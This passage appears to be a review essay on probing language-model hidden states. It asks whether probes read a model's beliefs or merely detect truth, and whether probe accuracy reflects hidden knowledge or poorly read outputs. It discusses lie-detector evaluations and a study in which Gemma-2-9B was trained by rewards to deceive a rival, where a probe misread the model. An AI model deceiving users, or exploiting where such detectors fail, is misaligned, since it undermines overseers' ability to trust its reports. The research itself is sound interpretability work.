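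If the hidden states contain no such clue, the best the probe can do on new statements is to report the model's beliefs with a confidence of 0.8. So training on truth labels doesn't always produce a truth detector, but it favours one whenever both kinds of probe are possible.

### Labels from people and labels from the model

We can check on a map that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that we don't know how a given model would label it. The model may have learned the right country or the wrong one, or it may never have encountered Bissau. Standard training teaches the probe to output "false" in all three cases. They argue that this biases the probe towards the labels people chose and away from the model's own.

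They propose a third label for statements on which the model has no view. On their account, a statement is true for the model if what the model learned in training gives it enough support, false if its negation has enough support, and neither if both have too little. A probe with only two labels has to classify the third kind as true or false, even though the model has no belief for it to read. Those classifications still count toward the probe's accuracy when they happen to be correct.

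Their own probe combines three linear classifiers, one each for true, false and neither. It is trained on every token of a statement and learns which ones are informative, whereas most probes use only the last token. It can also abstain when it can't assign a single label.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three datasets of statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. The datasets contain about 22,700 statements, and roughly half are negated. For the third label, they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for random guessing.

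They compared their probe with asking the model in a multiple-choice prompt, and with several other probes. One was the mean-difference probe, a common type whose weights are the average hidden state for true statements minus the average for false ones. These are some of the scores for city locations.

| Model | Asking the model | Mean-difference probe, last token | Mean-difference probe, whole sentence | Three-way probe, whole sentence |
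|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B, chat version | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-2-9B, chat version | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat version | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B, base version | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that common probes sometimes do worse than prompting the model. The result depends heavily on which tokens the probe reads. When the mean-difference probe read only the last token, it beat prompting in 47 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, all except Qwen-2.5-14B on the city statements. When it had to find the claim within the whole sentence, prompting worked better for 14 of the 16 models on the city statements. The probe often classified words like "the" and "city" with high confidence, before the sentence had made any claim.

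The mean-difference probe also did poorly on unfamiliar subjects. After training on one dataset, it averaged between 0.21 and 0.43 on the other two, even at the last token. The three-way probe averaged between 0.63 and 0.81 without abstaining, though some of this advantage arose because only its training data included invented names. Still, a probe that reads a model's beliefs about cities should also read its beliefs about medicines, and the mean-difference probe mostly failed to carry over in this way.

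The three-way probe's high scores don't show that it reads the model's own labels. For statements about real cities, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took the labels from the facts, in both training and testing. If a model believed that Bissau is in Congo, the three-way probe would be marked wrong for reporting this, just as an ordinary probe would. The third label covers cases where the model has no belief, but not cases where its belief is false. Their objection to truth labels is sound, but it therefore applies to their own probe too. Even when it uses the third label, the probe may only have learned to recognise strange names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names are a stand-in for real gaps in a model's knowledge and need further checking.

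### The negation test

A probe can be very accurate without detecting truth either. In Levinstein and Herrmann's 2023 test, negating science statements reduced probe accuracy from about 83% to 41%. If adding "not" had never changed the probes' outputs, they would have been right about only 17% of the negated statements. The outputs therefore seem to have changed for some statements, but for far too few.

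Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on all seven sets of affirmative statements, including the science facts whose negations were in the test, and on 550 labelled negations of statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated science statements rose to only 53% at the last layer and 60% at the best of the three layers they tried. They concluded that the original probes had probably not found a representation of truth.

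Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute a probe's failures to the model instead of the probe itself. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six with the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues infer that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that a simple probe can find it when they do. However, they counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low standard.

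They also tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. The probes' AUC on statements about animals was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. So, at least on these statements, a simple probe can't separate true from false without something the model has learned.

Newer results also suggest that a probe's errors come partly from the model. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes probes trained on simple statements about which country a city is in. In the base versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, these probes tended to score false negated statements above true ones. They seem to have tracked whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the rest of the sentence. After the models were fine-tuned on example responses, the same kind of probe scored the true negated statements higher.

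The base models had also judged the negated statements poorly. If a model overlooks the word "not" and takes "Tripoli is not in Libya" to be true, a probe that reads the model's beliefs correctly should make the same mistake. So failing the negation test shows that a probe isn't a general truth detector, but it doesn't show that the probe misreads beliefs. *Represented but misread* doesn't report whether the models' answers matched the probe's scores statement by statement, which would be better evidence of whether the probe reads beliefs.

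### Properties that coincide with truth

Researchers can fix the problem with negation by adding negated sentences to the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann raise a more general worry, which no amount of data would remove. On any set of statements that people can label, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being true and commonly believed, true and easy to check online, or accepted by scientists. A probe that detected one of these properties would be just as accurate on those statements as one that detected truth.

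A dataset of plain facts and plain falsehoods can't separate truth from common belief, because nearly everyone who has a view accepts the facts and rejects the falsehoods. Adding popular misconceptions, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, would separate the two. But it wouldn't separate truth from "true and commonly believed", because a misconception has neither property. For that, researchers would need truths that few people believe. Specialists could supply some, but "true and known to specialists" would still match every label. Researchers can't add truths that no one knows, because no one could label them.

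This limit matters because people want to use probes on questions they can't answer themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein give examples such as whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct and whether climate change will cause a global recession by 2050. A truth detector and a detector of expert consensus might give the same answers for every statement in a test set but different answers to questions like these.

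The labels can also be wrong. Azaria and Mitchell's science statements include the claim that humans have five senses. Levinstein and Herrmann consider this not clearly true, because people also have senses such as balance. When a label matches a common but mistaken belief, a probe that detects common belief will score higher than one that detects truth.

Some of these alternatives are more plausible than others. It's hard to see why a model would compute whether a claim is both true and easy to check online. But representing how likely a claim is to appear would help a model predict text, and likely claims are often true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief. It also reports that a probe trained to separate falsehoods that people believed in an earlier era from other falsehoods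 had weights almost unrelated to those of the truth probe. So the truth probe probably wasn't just detecting that somebody has believed a claim, though it could still have been detecting how plausible the claim sounds.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how misleading such a coincidence can be. A prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model is supposed to tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one. With allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could be detecting either.

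Jayabahu trained such a probe on a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to deceive rivals every time. In conversations with rivals, the probe's AUC for the true value was 0.006, averaged over three versions of the model. Because the required answer with rivals is always the opposite of the true value, its AUC for the required answer was 0.994. Someone who regarded it as a truth probe might conclude that the model had hidden or lost the truth, but a second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, detected the true value perfectly from the same hidden states.

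The second probe doesn't show that the model believed the true value. The prompt stated the value, so the probe may have found a copy of the prompt in the hidden states. The probe also had about twice as many training examples as the first. The clearer lesson, from a comparison that Jayabahu made with Llama-3.1-8B, is that two probes can both be perfectly accurate in one setting but behave almost oppositely in another. Both were 100% accurate on new conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

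### Where truth and belief nearly coincide

Defenders of probes can reply that a model's beliefs are seldom false on questions it is good at. Herrmann and Levinstein apply their accuracy condition only to such questions, and they regard true beliefs as a starting point for later work on systematically false ones. If the model in the earlier example had false beliefs about 1% of statements instead of 20%, a belief reader with a confidence of 0.9 would have an average penalty of 0.127, against 0.105 for the truth detector. Training would then push much less strongly toward the truth detector.

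The reply is least helpful where probes have the largest surplus. A probe can't be much more accurate than a model that is nearly always right, so large surpluses occur where the model answers badly, as when Mistral-7B did no better than chance at comparing numbers. To apply the reply there, we would have to assume that the model's beliefs are much more accurate than its answers, which is what is in dispute.

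Another response is to train the probe only on statements the model gets right. Gekhman and colleagues did this by choosing training questions that the model had answered correctly. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a similar filter for its evaluations. The researchers asked each question five times with the model acting as a helpful assistant, and discarded questions on which its answer disagreed with the facts. They define the model's default belief as the position it consistently takes in this role when it has no incentive to lie.

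In the ten-statement example, this filter would remove the two false beliefs. The belief reader and the truth detector would then both have an average penalty of 0.105, so training would no longer favor one over the other. Truth and belief would coincide throughout the training data, much as truth and the required answer do in Jayabahu's conversations with allies, and a probe trained on that data could follow either one when they conflict.

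There is some reason to expect a probe trained on filtered data to follow belief. If a model keeps track of what it holds true and relies on this when it writes, the signal should be fairly prominent in its hidden states, whereas clues that one of its beliefs is mistaken are likely to be fainter and less regular. Training would then probably pick up the belief signal first. But this argument assumes that the model has such a signal, and the probe's accuracy on filtered data can't confirm that it does. Filtering is a good way to avoid teaching a probe to correct the model, but testing whether the probe corrects the model anyway requires statements that the model gets wrong.

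### Detecting falsehoods and detecting lies

A truth detector would be valuable even if it didn't read beliefs. Bao and colleagues suggest using a probe to select which of a model's answers to trust. A doctor who asks a model whether two drugs interact needs to know whether the answer is right, not whether the model believed it. When the model's belief is false, a probe that detects the truth is more useful to the doctor than one that detects the belief.

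Even a perfect truth detector could not show by itself that a model is lying. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are true and sincere, 150 are sincere mistakes and 50 are lies. The truth detector would flag all 200 false answers, including the 150 sincere mistakes, whereas a perfect belief reader would flag only the 50 lies.

An investigator could separate many of the lies from the mistakes by asking the model the same questions when it has no incentive to lie, as in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. If it then gives the right answers, it probably knew them when it gave the wrong ones. But this evidence comes from comparing the model's answers with each other and with the facts, and an investigator who knows the facts doesn't need a truth detector to spot false answers. The detector would be more useful on questions that nobody can answer, but there would be no way to check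 that it still detects truth there.

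## The view that most of the surplus comes from reading the model's answers badly

A probe's surplus can also be large because researchers have underestimated the accuracy of the model's own answers. If they ask a question in a form the model handles badly, or apply the wrong cutoff to its output scores, they will record low accuracy for the model and a large surplus for the probe, even when the outputs contain nearly everything the probe detects. Villuri and colleagues make the most detailed case for this view.

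### A model that says yes to everything

Their logic test asked whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half were valid conclusions with one change of meaning, such as an added negation. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" every time, so it was right half the time. The probe classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly, a surplus of almost 40 points, even though it hadn't trained on any of their logical structures.

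Part of the probe's success had little to do with logic. Adding "not" to a sentence often makes it sound odd, whatever the premises are. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the model's input, a probe still ranked the conclusions with an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises included. Replacing the premises with those from another item gave a similar AUC of 0.828. The premises hardly mattered for negated conclusions, where the AUC without them was 0.933. They mattered a great deal for conclusions that reversed who did what to whom, which use exactly the same words as the valid ones. For these, including the premises raised the AUC from 0.592 to 0.915. So the hidden states do contain information about whether the conclusion follows, though less than the overall AUC suggests.

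Villuri and colleagues then checked how much of this information reached the output. The logit margin, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", ranked the conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. But the margin was above 0 for all 1,200 items, so the model answered "yes" every time and its answers were useless. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above 0.

The number line below shows ten invented items with the same problem. V marks a valid conclusion and x an invalid one.

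```
                    x x  xVx   VxV V  V
|---------|---------|---------|---------|
0         1         2         3         4
^                            ^
model's                      fitted
cutoff                       cutoff
```

The model answers "yes" whenever the margin is above 0. All ten margins are above 0, so it is correct about the five valid conclusions and wrong about the five invalid ones. But the valid conclusion has the higher margin in 22 of the 25 valid-invalid pairs, an AUC of 0.88. Moving the cutoff to 2.9 puts four of the five conclusions in each group on the correct side and raises accuracy from 50% to 80% without changing any margin.

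For the real items, Villuri and colleagues always tested the cutoff on a logical structure they hadn't used to choose it. The cutoff averaged 2.93, and accuracy rose to 81.0%. Adjusting the cutoff, a single number that adds no information about any particular conclusion, removed 31 of the 40 points.

Finding the cutoff didn't require labels. Placing it at the median margin, so that half the answers become "no", also gave 81.0%. This method still uses the outside knowledge that half the conclusions were valid. A common correction that doesn't use this knowledge measures the model's bias towards "yes" by replacing the question's content with meaningless placeholders. It reached only 55.9%.

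### What moves the cutoff

Putting four solved examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy to 81.4%, almost exactly what the fitted cutoff achieved. The model's ranking of the conclusions barely improved (from 0.880 to 0.893), but its average margin fell from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above 0. The examples therefore seem to have worked mostly by moving the margins back to where the model's own cutoff could separate them, rather than by teaching the model logic.

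To test whether this was specific to one prompt, Villuri and colleagues tried 120 combinations of model, wording, answer labels and order of options. In the 90 that used meaningful labels, such as "yes" and "no", accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from 0, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Once the average was more than about two standard deviations from 0, the model did no better than guessing, however well its margins ranked the items. The ranking varied much less from prompt to prompt than the accuracy did.

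The other 30 combinations used arbitrary letters, for example "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't. With one order of options, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round, which no choice of cutoff can fix. The model had apparently matched the letters with the wrong verdicts, which is a different failure from a bias towards "yes".

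The 0.6-billion-parameter model already had the bias before any chat training, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above 0, so training it to be agreeable can't have been the original cause. The 4-billion-parameter model had almost no bias at that stage.

When Qwen3-0.6B could reason in writing for up to 2,048 tokens before answering, its accuracy rose to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's. This closes the gap without access to hidden states, but it supports the view less strongly than the fitted cutoff does. The model does more computation when it reasons, so it may have worked out verdicts that it had not reached when the probe read its states.

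### Larger models

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy in forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy of margin with fitted cutoff | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Accuracy of probe | 89.8% | 95.0% | – |
| AUC of margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

Villuri and colleagues scored 84.8% of the 8-billion-parameter model's 1,200 free-text replies on logic as correct, a lower share than for the model half its size. They counted 113 replies as wrong because they contained neither "yes" nor "no". The larger model was right in 93.7% of the others. A researcher who compared a probe with the 84.8% would find a surplus of several points that came from the format of the replies.

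The probe's advantage over the margin shrinks from 0.076 AUC in the smallest model to 0.010 and 0.008 in the larger ones, both barely distinguishable from zero. In Qwen3-4B, the margin also separates the average valid conclusion from the average invalid one by 3.74 standard deviations, the same distance as the probe's score. The weights this model learned in training were about as good for the task as the probe's weights, which were fitted to labels.

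For the 4-billion-parameter model, a badly placed cutoff can't explain the remaining surplus, because correcting the cutoff gained nothing. The model was wrong about 82 conclusions, and the probe was right about 52 of those (63.4%). Since the probe was ahead by only about 22 items overall, it must have been wrong about roughly 30 conclusions that the model judged correctly. The two therefore disagreed on about 80 conclusions, even though the surplus was under two points. The view explains why large surpluses are large, but leaves many individual disagreements unexplained.

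### Three diagnoses

Villuri and colleagues propose comparing the probe with the margin before drawing any conclusion from a surplus. The comparison can have three results.

| Diagnosis | Logit margin | Probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad threshold | Ranks items well, though the answers are poor | Ranks items well | Moving the cutoff |
| Verdict missed by the output | Ranks items worse than the probe does | Ranks items well | Access to hidden states |
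| No verdict present | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing to recover |

A model can have more than one of these problems. In Qwen3-0.6B, most of the surplus came from a bad threshold, but the 0.076 difference in AUC suggests that the output also missed a little.

A second task, about mazes, tested whether the method would find a verdict where there was none. The wording gave no clue to the right answer, and a probe given only the proposed answer scored exactly 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered "yes" to every question. On mazes of four to six steps, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so both were only slightly better than chance, even with 1,600 items. A linear probe can't rule out a verdict stored in a more complicated form, but this result shows that the method doesn't automatically produce large surpluses.

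On mazes of two or three steps, the probe scored 0.704 and the margin 0.587. This difference of 0.118 is larger than any in the logic task, which counts somewhat against the view. The output seems to leave out the most information when the model can only partly do a task.

### Training on the outputs as well

Besides the logic task, in which a model judges an answer, Villuri and colleagues asked models to write their own conclusions and tried to predict which ones were correct. Ten simple features of the written answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, did as well as a probe when keyword matching supplied the labels (an AUC of 0.870 against 0.856). When two stronger language models labeled the answers more carefully, the features clearly outperformed the probe for the 4-billion-parameter model (0.947 against 0.818 on the strict standard). Adding the hidden states to the features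 didn't improve the predictions.

The reason is that these models often failed by writing fragments and half-finished sentences, which are obviously wrong. Villuri and colleagues conclude that a probe's success at predicting errors can't show that a model has hidden knowledge unless simpler features of the text fail to predict those errors. They don't conclude that the hidden states contained no such knowledge.

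In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) applied the same idea to cybersecurity questions. They trained classifiers on the model's outputs as well as its hidden states, and measured how much the hidden states added. The output classifiers could use the prompt, the text of the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers.

In one task, models had to recall the official identifier of an attack technique or a software weakness, and errors were invented identifiers. The hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B predicted these errors with an AUC of 0.944, but a classifier using the combined outputs reached 0.989, and adding the hidden states raised this by only 0.0016. On multiple-choice questions, adding the hidden states raised the AUC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B. The gain for Llama fell to 0.039 when the output classifier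 could also use the explanations Llama wrote with its answers.

These results show that hidden states often add little to a good error detector. They are less informative about whether the model's answers expressed its judgment, because some of the "outputs" are not evidence of the model's view. For example, a classifier given only the invented identifier reached an AUC of 0.983, presumably because models invent the same identifiers repeatedly and the classifier can learn to recognize them.

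Recent claims of large surpluses still sometimes omit such comparisons. In *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026), models classified requests by three properties, including whether a request needs outside information and whether it changes anything in the world. Probes got all three right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests, while the models' written answers, after four examples, got all three right for 54.4% to 69.5%. Choo and colleagues called the information "structured but silent" because of this gap of 25 to 38 points.

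However, a classifier that used no language model, only counts of words and letter sequences, was right 86.0% of the time after training on the same 1,600 labelled requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, this classifier accounts for 18 of the probe's 26 extra points. The categories also follow special conventions. "Find a hotel", for example, counts as changing nothing, even if the user obviously means to book one. Such rules are easier to apply after seeing 1,600 examples than after seeing four. Choo and colleagues caution that the two methods had unequal access and that other prompts might bring out the same labels. They don't report how the models' output scores would have done with a fitted cutoff.

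### An earlier sorting of disagreements

Liu and colleagues made a related argument in 2023. If a model is right 70% of the time and a probe 75%, it is tempting to suppose that the model knows the truth about the extra 5% and states something else. Liu and colleagues tested this by looking at how confident each of them was. They counted a probability above two-thirds for the correct answer as confidently right, one below one-third as confidently wrong, and anything in between as unsure. They then sorted the disagreements into three types:

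- Confabulation: the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- "Deception": the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues took the word from earlier work and did not mean to imply any intention.
- Heterogeneity: the probe and the model do well on different groups of questions.

Only "deception" resembles the popular picture of a model that knows the right answer but gives another. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1 and the probe gives it 0.55. The probe is scored as correct, though its probability is only slightly above 0.5. Liu and colleagues found that much of the probes' advantage came from cases like this. The probes were better calibrated, so they tended to give probabilities near 0.5 where the models were confidently wrong.

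Of the three datasets, only CREAK, which consists of crowdsourced claims, produced many cases of "deception". The probe also made many errors on CREAK, and GPT-J's answers were right 50.4% of the time. A model biased towards one answer would score about this badly, as Qwen3-0.6B did, but Liu and colleagues did not fit a cutoff to check for such a bias. They used one prompt template per experiment and thought better ones probably existed, especially for CREAK.

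Their evidence for heterogeneity is that averaging the model's probabilities with the probe's, using a weight chosen on 500 other questions, often did better than either alone. On science questions, GPT-J was right 84.1% of the time, the probe 88.6%, and the combination 90.5%. The model's answers therefore contained useful information that the probe's did not, which would be odd if the probe simply gave a clearer view of everything the model knew.

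Liu and colleagues also trained a smaller model, GPT2-XL, on labelled questions. Its answers then beat a probe on the original model by 6.9 points on the science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on questions from web searches. This comparison is fairer in one respect, because the model, like the probe, was trained on labels. But the training changed the model, so its new answers may reflect things it didn't know before.

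### Gains over log-probability scoring

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reported some of the largest surpluses. They gave a model a question followed by a candidate answer and saved the last token's hidden state. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average hidden state for the wrong answers from the hidden state for the correct answer. The average of these differences is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the method picks the candidate whose hidden state lies furthest along it.

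On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the direction raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy from 48% to 80%. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, it raised the accuracy of five models from 29–40% to 72–81%, with gains of 38 to 52 points. Armstrong and colleagues inferred that models contain more information about correctness than they use in their outputs.

The lower figures in these comparisons came from log-probability scoring. The researchers averaged the log-probabilities of each candidate's tokens and took the candidate with the highest average as the model's choice. They never showed the model the options side by side or asked it to choose. The score measures how likely the model is to write those words, which depends on how common the phrase is as well as on whether it is true. This is particularly unfair for TruthfulQA, since people often write popular misconceptions.

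A fairer test would show the model all the options, labelled with letters, and ask it to choose one. Armstrong and colleagues used log-probability scoring as their baseline on both benchmarks, so some or all of the surplus on science questions may come from how they read the outputs. The science direction also did not help when a model wrote its own answers to trivia questions. Using it to choose among five answers gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for taking the most probable token at each step. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the written answers being longer and more varied in form.

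Part of the gain on TruthfulQA may come from the style of the answers. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a classifier that uses only six surface features of a TruthfulQA answer, without the question. It was right 68.9% of the time on a balanced set of true and false answers. True answers in this benchmark often deny something, because the questions invite a mistaken belief. A direction fitted to 50 TruthfulQA questions could learn this style, whereas one fitted to science questions could not, and the science direction gained only 5 to 13 points on TruthfulQA. This result fits the style explanation but doesn't prove it, because a real difference in how models represent misconceptions would produce the same pattern. The 68.9% also isn't directly comparable with the TruthfulQA direction's score, because the direction chose among several answers per question.

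### What survives a better reading

Defenders of hidden knowledge can accept all this and point out that a gap remains. The gap is small in the logic task, but that task is artificial, the models have at most 8 billion parameters, and the premises are in the prompt. Checking an inference is also different from recalling a fact, such as who married whom. On recall questions, Gekhman and colleagues found that a probe ranked answers better than P(True) did. A badly chosen cutoff can't explain that difference, because changing the cutoff doesn't change the ranking.

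*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a much larger gap in ranking, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.97 for internal probes and 0.44 to 0.64 for methods based on outputs. A fitted cutoff can't explain that gap either. But an AUC near or below 0.5 can also result from reading the wrong part of the output, as Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. The default P(True) method in lm-polygraph, a widely used software library, records the probability of the word "True". On many questions, the three Qwen3 models they tested would have written a letter instead. The default scores ranked answers no better than chance on one benchmark and worse than chance on trivia questions. When Guo and colleagues gave the models the start of a reply and compared the probabilities of the letters, the AUC on trivia rose to 0.868. A probe would have had a large surplus over the default method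 but a modest one at most over the repaired method.

The best evidence for the reply comes from larger models and ordinary benchmarks. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), Jang, Lee and colleagues asked models whether a proposed answer was correct, varying only the instructions for replying. In some prompts, the model was to reply "no" if the answer was correct. In others, the question was whether the answer was incorrect. The main results cover four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, tested on school mathematics, trivia and exam questions.

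These changes made the models' outputs less accurate. The AUC of the output scores was 0.665 with the negated question and 0.617 when "no" meant correct. A probe trained on the ordinary question also did poorly, at 0.650 and 0.640. Jang and colleagues then compared hidden states for the same item under different instructions, found a few directions along which the states consistently differed, and removed those directions from the probe's weights. They did this without labels and without the instructions on which they later tested the probe. Its AUC recovered to 0.802 and 0.781.

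AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a misplaced threshold can't explain the outputs' poor performance here. The information wasn't missing either, since the corrected probe could read it. The verdict was lost in the output, much as it was with the reversed letters in Villuri and colleagues' experiment. A 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Under the negated question, the uncorrected probe fell to 0.42, while the corrected probe did nearly as well as a probe trained on that question.

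The result also supports the view it challenges, because the failure depends on awkward instructions. Based on the averages Jang and colleagues report, the output scores had an AUC of about 0.79 with the ordinary question, less than 0.03 below the probe's 0.815. A researcher who asked that question could therefore have read most of the models' verdicts from their outputs.

### Whether a logit margin is an answer

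The view counts the logit margin as part of what the model expresses. If the margin is instead an internal state, the logic experiment shows that Qwen3-0.6B did have hidden knowledge, though it was unusually easy to find.

One reason to count the margin as output is that the model's own weights produce it, without any labels from researchers. Another is that people can estimate it without looking inside the model. If the model chooses between the two words at random according to their probabilities, a margin of 3.5 gives "yes" 97% of the time and a margin of 2.3 gives "yes" 91% of the time. Anyone could detect that difference by asking the same question several hundred times and counting the answers.

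On the other hand, language models often run with the randomness turned off, so they always write the most probable word. The difference between 2.3 and 3.5 then has no effect on the answer, because only the sign of the margin matters, and for Qwen3-0.6B the sign never changed. The score contains information that separates valid conclusions from invalid ones, but the model's answers don't depend on that information.

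Scores for words the model is very unlikely to write are even further from being answers. In the trivia test of Guo and colleagues, "True" and "False" together typically had a probability below one in ten million, yet comparing their scores gave an AUC of 0.860. Although such a comparison uses the output layer, it's hard to see why it should count as the model's answer when a probe's score doesn't.

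Correcting the cutoff also doesn't show that the model believed the corrected verdict. At a margin of 2.3, Qwen3-0.6B gives "yes" a probability of 91%, but the fitted cutoff of 2.93 changes the verdict to "no". An auditor who treated the corrected verdicts as the model's real opinions would say it had misreported its view of about half the conclusions, even though it gave "yes" the higher probability for every one of them.

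## Whether the surplus depends on this model in particular

Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of true-or-false questions correctly, and a probe on its hidden states gets 85% right. To check whether this 15-point surplus depends on the model, researchers can run the same questions through a different model and train a probe on its hidden states with the same labels. If the new probe also scores 85%, it matches the surplus without using anything inside the original model. The score alone is then not evidence that either probe reads the original model's beliefs. The same is true if the second probe uses a text encoder, a network that turns a passage into a list of numbers for uses such as search, and does just as well. Control tasks can't reveal this because they change the labels and keep the model the same.

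Even if the two probes tie, the probe on this model could still be reading its beliefs, because two models can believe the same thing. Language models learn from much the same text, so we would expect them to share many beliefs, including false ones. A tie only removes one argument that the probe reads beliefs, namely that it must have found something special in this model to be so accurate.

A probe can detect errors in a text without access to the model that wrote it. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had four "observer" models read answers that six other models, including GPT-4, had written from source documents. Linear probes on the observers' hidden states detected answers containing unsupported claims with an AUC of 0.879 to 0.894. When the researchers asked the observers directly, the AUC was only 0.418 to 0.728, though they tried just one prompt. So a probe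 can have a large surplus over its model's own verdicts even when that model didn't write the text. One of these probes detected GPT-4's errors with an AUC of 0.811. The researchers don't report how well probes on the writers' own states would have done. But whether a source supports an answer depends only on the two texts, and the observer can read both.

### Predicting whether a model will be right

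A model's own states should matter more when the label is a fact about that model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, rather than whether a statement is true. Such a probe might predict that Llama will name the capital of Chad correctly without containing any information about what the capital is. The label can also differ between models, since Llama may get a question right that Gemma gets wrong.

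Ashuach and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Three of their datasets test factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two test mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). The probes read the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer. For each model, they trained one probe on its own states and others on the states of the other two models and of a text encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. All the probes for a given model had the same labels, which recorded whether that model answered correctly.

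The table shows the AUC of the probe on the model's own states minus the AUC of the best outside probe, averaged over layers. Each range covers the datasets of that type.

| Model | Facts, all questions | Facts, disagreements | Mathematics, all questions | Mathematics, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 to +0.021 | +0.023 to +0.034 | −0.025 to −0.006 | −0.035 to −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.012 to +0.002 | +0.018 to +0.032 | −0.014 to −0.005 | −0.011 to +0.012 |
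| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 to −0.005 | +0.015 to +0.016 | −0.011 to 0.000 | −0.060 to −0.004 |

On the full sets of questions, Gemma was the only model whose own states had an advantage, and only for facts. Gemma's states were usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' success, so they may simply represent questions better.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding a real difference. On average, two models were either both right or both wrong on 77% to 83% of the factual questions and 72% to 82% of the mathematical ones. Suppose Gemma and Llama agree on 80 out of 100 questions. A probe that perfectly predicted whether Gemma was right would also be correct about Llama on those 80 and wrong on the other 20, even if it contained no information about Llama.

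They therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions, because a retrained probe could have succeeded by predicting the other model's result and reversing it. On these disagreements, a model's own states had a statistically significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but not in mathematics. Replacing the linear probes with small neural networks gave the same pattern.

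The factual advantage is small. Ashuach and colleagues put it at about 5%, meaning that probes on the model's own states closed about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe's AUC and a perfect AUC of 1. Their figures imply that these probes had an AUC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disagreements, at best slightly better than guessing. Using the best layer instead of an average raised the advantage to as much as 0.081, for Gemma on TriviaQA.

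Choosing questions on which the models disagree also puts the outside probes at a disadvantage. If a probe on Gemma's states relies on signs that Gemma will succeed, those signs will mislead it about Llama on these questions. A probe on Llama's states could then be more accurate even if those states contained nothing specific to Llama. This objection makes the size of the gap hard to interpret, but it can't remove the effect entirely, because it holds only if at least one model's states carry information about that model's own success.

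The change in the advantage across layers also fits the idea that it comes from the model retrieving what it had learned. For factual questions, the advantage was around zero in the early layers, became reliably positive around layers 10 to 15, and grew after that. In mathematics, success may depend more on how hard the problem is, which any model can estimate. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, also had an advantage on disagreements in TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but not in Mintaka.

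Much of what the probes used was general familiarity with the topic. Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses…", and trained new probes on the model's states for the list. These probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing on the factual datasets, and 76% on MATH. On GSM1K, a set of school word problems, they did no better than chance.

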